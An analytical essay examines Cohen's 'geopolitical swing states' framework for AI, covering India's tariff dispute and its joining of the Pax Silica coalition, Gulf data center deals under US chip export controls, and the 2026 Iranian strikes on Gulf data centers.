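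Soliman's point about security guarantees is a stronger objection, particularly to the AI lists. Of Goldman's sixteen countries, five belong to NATO, and Japan, South Korea and Australia have defense treaties with the United States. Taiwan and Israel rely heavily on American weapons. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE host American forces. The other three, India, Brazil and Indonesia, are also the list's three demand creators. The countries that control the real chokepoints therefore depend on one of the two superpowers for their defense, and those with the most freedom to swing have the least scarce things to offer.

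A defender of the framework could reply that an ally with a chokepoint has leverage over its protector. When the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, it coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the necessary equipment. According to a US government commission that Cohen and Lee quote, the Dutch controls took effect about eight months after the Dutch government announced them. Chinese companies used the gap to order more equipment. Even if the delay was not a bargaining tactic, it shows that American policy could not take full effect until the Dutch government acted.

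The Netherlands did eventually impose the controls. It had real influence over when and how they applied, but it was never likely to side with China, so "swing" is a strange word for its role. Taiwan is even more constrained, since it can hardly offer its chips to the side that might invade. Its leaders have called its chip industry a "silicon shield" because other countries have a reason to protect it. Cohen and Lee also cite the argument, from a Council on Foreign Relations report, that the industry could make an attack more likely because Beijing might want to control it.

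Guarantees do not always prevent a country from swinging, either. Turkey, a NATO member, received a Russian air-defense system in 2019. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter program and later imposed sanctions. Soliman's argument therefore works best as a claim that an ally can defy its protector but has more to lose by doing so than India does.

Carnegie Endowment researchers have framed the prospects of such countries less hopefully than Goldman, which described a short window for gaining lasting influence. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues, 2026) discusses four possible futures for these countries, and its title presents the goal as survival.

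### India in 2025 and 2026

India is the best test of both Cohen's and Soliman's arguments because it is on every list and has no American security guarantee. In August 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, with half of that a penalty for buying Russian oil. Days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first trip to China in seven years and met Xi Jinping. In December he hosted Vladimir Putin in New Delhi.

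The United States and India announced the outline of a trade deal in February 2026. Washington agreed to cut the tariff to 18 percent and drop the penalty, and President Trump said that India would stop buying Russian oil. Later that month India joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition meant to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. India was not a member when the coalition launched two months earlier.

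India's choices support Cohen's answer to the complaint about two sides. Within seven months India repaired relations with China, hosted Putin and joined an American technology coalition, and no one could have predicted all three from a single label for its alignment.

India largely sided with the United States on technology. Cohen and Lee note that it banned 59 Chinese apps after a deadly border clash in 2020, though China remained its top trading partner, and began a joint technology initiative with Washington in January 2023. Pax Silica continued this alignment. India seems to swing on energy, arms and trade, but much less on AI, the subject of the list that now calls it a demand creator.

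The tariff dispute is harder for Cohen to explain. His explanation of why India could act freely over Ukraine held up for about two years, but then the United States punished India for the same behavior that had made it his model case. Much of what Washington offered in February was relief from a penalty it had imposed. His theory that great powers "court or thwart" swing states allows for this but does not predict it.

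India nevertheless held out for more than five months. Japan and South Korea, which depend on American protection, accepted tariffs of 15 percent in July 2025 and promised investments of $550 billion and $350 billion. This contrast fits Soliman's argument but is far from proving it, because both countries also sell a great deal to the United States and had commercial reasons to settle quickly.

By the time India signed Pax Silica, seven other countries on Goldman's list had also signed: Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Israel, Australia, Qatar and the UAE. Half of the sixteen "AI swing states" had thus joined an American coalition on AI supply chains ten months before the bank gave them that name. Pax Silica is a declaration, not a treaty, so they may still do business with China. But the claim that they will tip the balance in AI is incomplete without an explanation of what they would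 do differently if they had already chosen a side.

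## The Gulf states and AI data centers

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are the swing states Cohen has discussed most in connection with AI. In 2023 he counted them as swing states because of their capital. By late 2024 he had turned to hardware, which he considered the most urgent question in AI because the United States was running out of places to put it. The Gulf monarchies could offer energy, land and money.

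### The case for building abroad

Cohen made his argument in "The Next AI Debate Is About Geopolitics", a late-2024 article in *Foreign Policy*, and again in Goldman Sachs' *How AI could impact geopolitics* (2024), a podcast recorded that November. About 3,000 of the world's roughly 8,000 data centers were then in the United States, and less than 3 percent of their space was vacant. Many handled ordinary cloud services. AI chips need much more power in one place, and Cohen said converting old sites was too expensive, impractical or impossible.

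New data centers need electricity around the clock, and Cohen estimated that AI would require at least 35 more gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor produces about one). He thought that the United States had enough natural gas and nuclear energy in principle, but that people would object to the infrastructure needed to bring the power to data centers. Money was not the obstacle, since the biggest cloud companies planned to spend up to $1.1 trillion. Because of the expected opposition, he thought some of the capacity would have to go abroad, which he called an "overflow option".

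Governments can influence where companies build data centers, whereas geology determines where oil is. "It's ultimately nations, not nature," Cohen said in NBC Los Angeles' *Goldman Institute calls for 'data center diplomacy' as U.S. competes*. A country with spare energy, land and capital can therefore ask for something in return for hosting data centers.

Cohen concluded that Washington should choose data center hosts deliberately, which he called data center diplomacy. The financial blog ZeroHedge reproduced his summary for Goldman clients in *Geopolitics Of AI Infrastructure Becomes Next Debate* (2024). In it, he recommended pooling public and private money, dealing with security and privacy risks, and finding "able, willing, and trusted" partners. He suggested Canada, the Nordic countries, Japan, South Korea and the Arab Gulf states.

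In the podcast he liked none of the options very much. Democracies such as Canada and Australia would remain loyal, but they built slowly and faced the same local opposition as the United States. Indonesia and Malaysia had cheap power, but he thought they would very probably let Chinese companies use the capacity. The Gulf states could build quickly and pay for it, but he worried about what they would do in ten years, since China was still their largest trading partner. He expected a mixture of democracies and Gulf states, with a bias toward the Gulf.

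That concern reveals a tension in the proposal. Cohen considers the Gulf states influential because they can shift between the United States and China, but they are safe hosts for American AI only if they stay aligned with the United States on AI.

### Is the United States still short of space?

Cohen gave the United States 12 to 18 months to decide where to build data centers. That period ended in May 2026, and most of the construction had stayed in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts the American share of the world's high-performance AI computing at around 75 percent in 2025. OpenAI got the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. Goldman Sachs now expects another 52 gigawatts of capacity could come online in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through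 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). That is more than the 35 gigawatts Cohen gave as a minimum in 2024, though demand has also grown.

Public opposition to data centers in the United States has become a bigger problem. In *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (Arab Gulf States Institute, September 2026), Jesse Marks cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. Another survey found that local opposition had risen from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Cohen's political argument has therefore held up better than his claim that the country could not build enough data centers.

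Phillips-Robins and his co-authors also give reason to doubt that cheap energy is the Gulf's main attraction. They modeled the lifetime value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million. Speed matters more because each month of delay postpones nearly $200 million in revenue. Before accounting for war, the UAE ranked first and the United States second. In the UAE, a typical project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. The model relies mostly on public data, and they call their conclusions tentative.

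### The agreements of 2025

Both the UAE and Saudi Arabia had ties with Chinese technology companies, and Washington made loosening them one condition for getting American chips. The main Emirati company is G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, and the United States wanted it to cut ties with Huawei and ByteDance, according to Alzabin's *PetroCompute*. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that G42 said it was dropping its Chinese suppliers and would not deal with any company on the American export-control list. Saudi Arabia was reportedly taking steps to limit its involvement with Chinese firms.

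These concessions did not secure the chips. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could buy. In Hudson Institute's *The Future of the Gulf*, a public conversation in April 2026, Cohen said that Gulf governments had "burned the bridge with the Chinese" at Washington's request and that the United States then refused them access.

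President Trump rescinded the rule in May 2025, on the day he landed in Riyadh, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). Executives of several American technology companies traveled with him. The largest project announced on the trip was a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes OpenAI's Stargate UAE. Google had a $10 billion partnership with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. By November, Microsoft had committed $15.2 billion to the UAE, and Elon Musk's xAI had announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia.

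The agreements came with conditions. The UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to tighten its rules against passing American technology on to others. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

Much less has been built than announced. All these projects were still under construction in spring 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. OpenAI had planned to open the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity, during 2026. Emirati projects typically start running 22 months after approval, so one approved in May 2025 would start in March 2027. Most of the promised capacity was therefore probably not yet running in late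 2026.

### Who depends on whom?

The Gulf states supply land, power and much of the money, while the US government licenses the chips and American companies run most of the systems. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as interdependence over compute, meaning the chips and data centers that supply processing power for AI. It compares the relationship to the one that Gulf oil created.

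But data centers give their hosts less control than oil wells or Indonesia's nickel smelters do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips and servers make up most of the investment in an AI data center, and that operators replace them every three to six years. A Gulf host therefore has to keep asking Washington for new chips. If the United States refused, the host would keep the building and the power supply, but its chips would become outdated.

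Cohen recognized this limit in 2024. For AI that needs the most advanced chips, he said, the Gulf states had a "binary choice" between the United States and China in the short and medium term, and all of them were leaning toward the United States. He was firmer in April 2026, when he told the Hudson Institute audience that these countries "can't really swing in both directions when it comes to technology". In energy, by contrast, he expects the Gulf states to keep selling oil to China and to take market share there from Iran.

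The Gulf states have financial leverage. By Cohen's figures, the wealthy Gulf countries hold 40 percent of the world's $14.2 trillion in sovereign wealth. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to US-linked technology investments by early 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. This money probably helped them get better terms from Trump than from Biden, but it did not make them freer to turn to China. According to 中财网, Goldman's December 2026 report classes these countries as "capacity builders" and likewise warns that economic leverage may not bring geopolitical autonomy.

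According to Marks in *The Landlord Question*, Saudi Arabia is interested in an exchange for computing power that would let it influence long-term prices, as OPEC does for oil. This would be harder for Saudi Arabia than for OPEC's members, who own their oil and can decide how much to pump, because the United States has most of the computing capacity and also licenses the chips.

Analysts disagree about how much China could offer instead. Soliman (2025) argued in *Foreign Policy* that turning away willing Gulf partners would create a vacuum for China to fill. The 2025 essay *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* replied in effect that China could not yet produce enough advanced chips to make a much better offer. If so, the Gulf states' threat to turn to China was weak in 2025 but would strengthen as Chinese chip production improved.

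A Gulf state could also have hedged by buying American chips and renting them to Chinese companies, but a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes this much harder. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese demand for overseas computing power is strong. The Business Times reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to overseas data centers entirely.

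Under Cohen's theory, such a host would be in a strong position, but the new rule lets Washington decide how much computing power China gets. Hosts can still apply for licenses or serve Chinese customers on a small scale. They could also build separate sites with Chinese chips, though that might endanger their supply of American chips.

Some countries are still trying to work with both the United States and China. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.' As the U.S. and China divide the world* (2026) described Kazakhstan as benefiting from investment from both but in a "very precarious spot".

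### The March 2026 strikes

On February 28, 2026, Iran fired ballistic missiles at all six Gulf monarchies in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader. Marks writes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the Gulf governments had tried hard to prevent the war. In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain.

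*Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026) reports that the attacks caused major disruption to cloud services. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, including sites linked to Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. *Foreign Policy* reported that Iran later threatened the regional operations of 17 American companies and G42. Matchett said that data center operators had until then concentrated on cyberattacks rather than drones or missiles (*Matchett quoted in CNN on the Iran war's threat to desalination plants*, 2026).

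Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of insurance against war damage in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. They also ran their model for a short war and a long one. In the short war, with six months of delay and modest extra costs, the returns on an Emirati data center fell about 1.7 percent below those on an American one. In the long war, with a one-year delay, the UAE dropped to sixth of the ten countries, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

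Analysts disagreed about whether investors would leave. The Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES thought the companies would probably find continued exposure to the region's conflicts untenable. In *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026), the consultancy DGA Group expected most investors to regard the risk as manageable. Soliman argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) that Iran had wanted to make investors hesitate and had failed. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026), he disputed the proposal to move AI work to safer places. According to AGSI, American companies were still looking for capacity abroad in September, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE were still competing to provide it. That suggests delay and higher costs more than a withdrawal, although interest in a site may not lead to a finished data center.

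The war led Cohen to revise part of his account. In Goldman Sachs' *Navigating Tomorrow* (2025), published four months before the strikes, he described "a tale of two Middle Easts", one unstable and the other, mainly the Gulf, growing and modernizing. In April 2026, after visiting Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, he said the war had shown this division was not yet real, but he remained optimistic about the region in the long term.

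Cohen told an audience at the Hudson Institute that drones had probably not been among Silicon Valley's main worries about the data centers. A drone might leave only a small hole, he said, but Iran was good at spreading pictures of the damage and frightening businesses away. This matters especially to the UAE, which relies on attracting foreign workers. He expected a lasting ceasefire that would leave most of the underlying disputes unresolved and Iran still able to close the Strait of Hormuz.

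Cohen requires swing states to be "relatively stable", but the strikes show that this condition is vague. The Gulf governments stayed in control throughout, so their countries meet it if stability means order at home. They meet it much less well if stability means safety from attack, since Cohen says the UAE took more missiles than the other Gulf monarchies combined. He still calls these countries swing states, which suggests that he means order at home. A company choosing a site for a data center has to consider both. Cloud customers can move their work to another country during a war, which is not true of Congo's cobalt deposits.

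The Gulf states' alignment with the United States may also have made them less safe. CSIS asks whether it caused the threat rather than protecting against it. Iran had other reasons to attack its neighbors, but it chose many of its technology targets because they were American. Cohen had expected swing states to stop bargaining if the superpowers went to war with each other. In the Gulf, a war with Iran, a much weaker country, was enough to stop the bargaining, at least for a few weeks.

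### Objections and Cohen's likely answers

Phillips-Robins and two colleagues argue for building AI data centers in democracies, because the host countries will influence who controls the technology and what values it reflects. They warn that authoritarian governments could use it for repression and are more likely to hide accidents. They want democracies to approve projects faster and give each other's investors quick access. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* suggests Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway as more reliable hosts, and adds that selling chips to Gulf companies leaves fewer for American companies. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* introduces a Brookings Institution research project on the security risks of foreign sites.

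In 2024, Cohen agreed that the United States should try to build data centers in other democracies, but he thought relying on them entirely was risky because they might not finish the projects. The Carnegie timelines support him for Germany (42 months) and South Korea (40), even though South Korea was on his own list of partners. They do not support a general claim that democracies are slow, since the United States needs only two months longer than the UAE. Finland and Canada would also become faster than the UAE in a long war if their own timelines did not change. The strikes have weakened Cohen's case for favoring the Gulf.

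**Middle powers have little influence over frontier AI.** In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company extended Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction. Winter-Levy and his two co-authors see this as evidence that much of the world depends on American decisions for access to the best AI. They expect such restrictions to become more severe if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. Brookings researchers reach a similar view in *Middle power AI agency*, but think middle powers could preserve some choice by acting together.

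Cohen would probably accept the point about advanced AI, since he has said much the same about chips. He would add that the Gulf states can still bargain over oil and investment. He might also point out that Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend finding a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, which is close to Cohen's own advice. But hosting data centers is not much of a chokepoint while most of the world's AI computing is in the United States. Cohen expects swing states to act alone rather than collectively. He did say in April that the war had united the Gulf monarchies more than anything he had seen before, but against Iran rather than on technology.

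Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms are writing the rules of the AI era. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and governments compete to attract such companies. Cohen said in 2024 that Gulf governments wanted American firms to see the value of setting up there for its own sake, which suggests that these governments needed the firms more than the firms needed them.

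Cohen would reply that nations decide where companies can build. Export controls are good evidence for that, and so is the order that made Anthropic, one of the strongest AI companies in the world, withdraw its best models from foreign customers. But the United States made the decision in both cases. A Gulf government can refuse Microsoft a site, but it cannot force Microsoft to build there or authorize the export of the chips.
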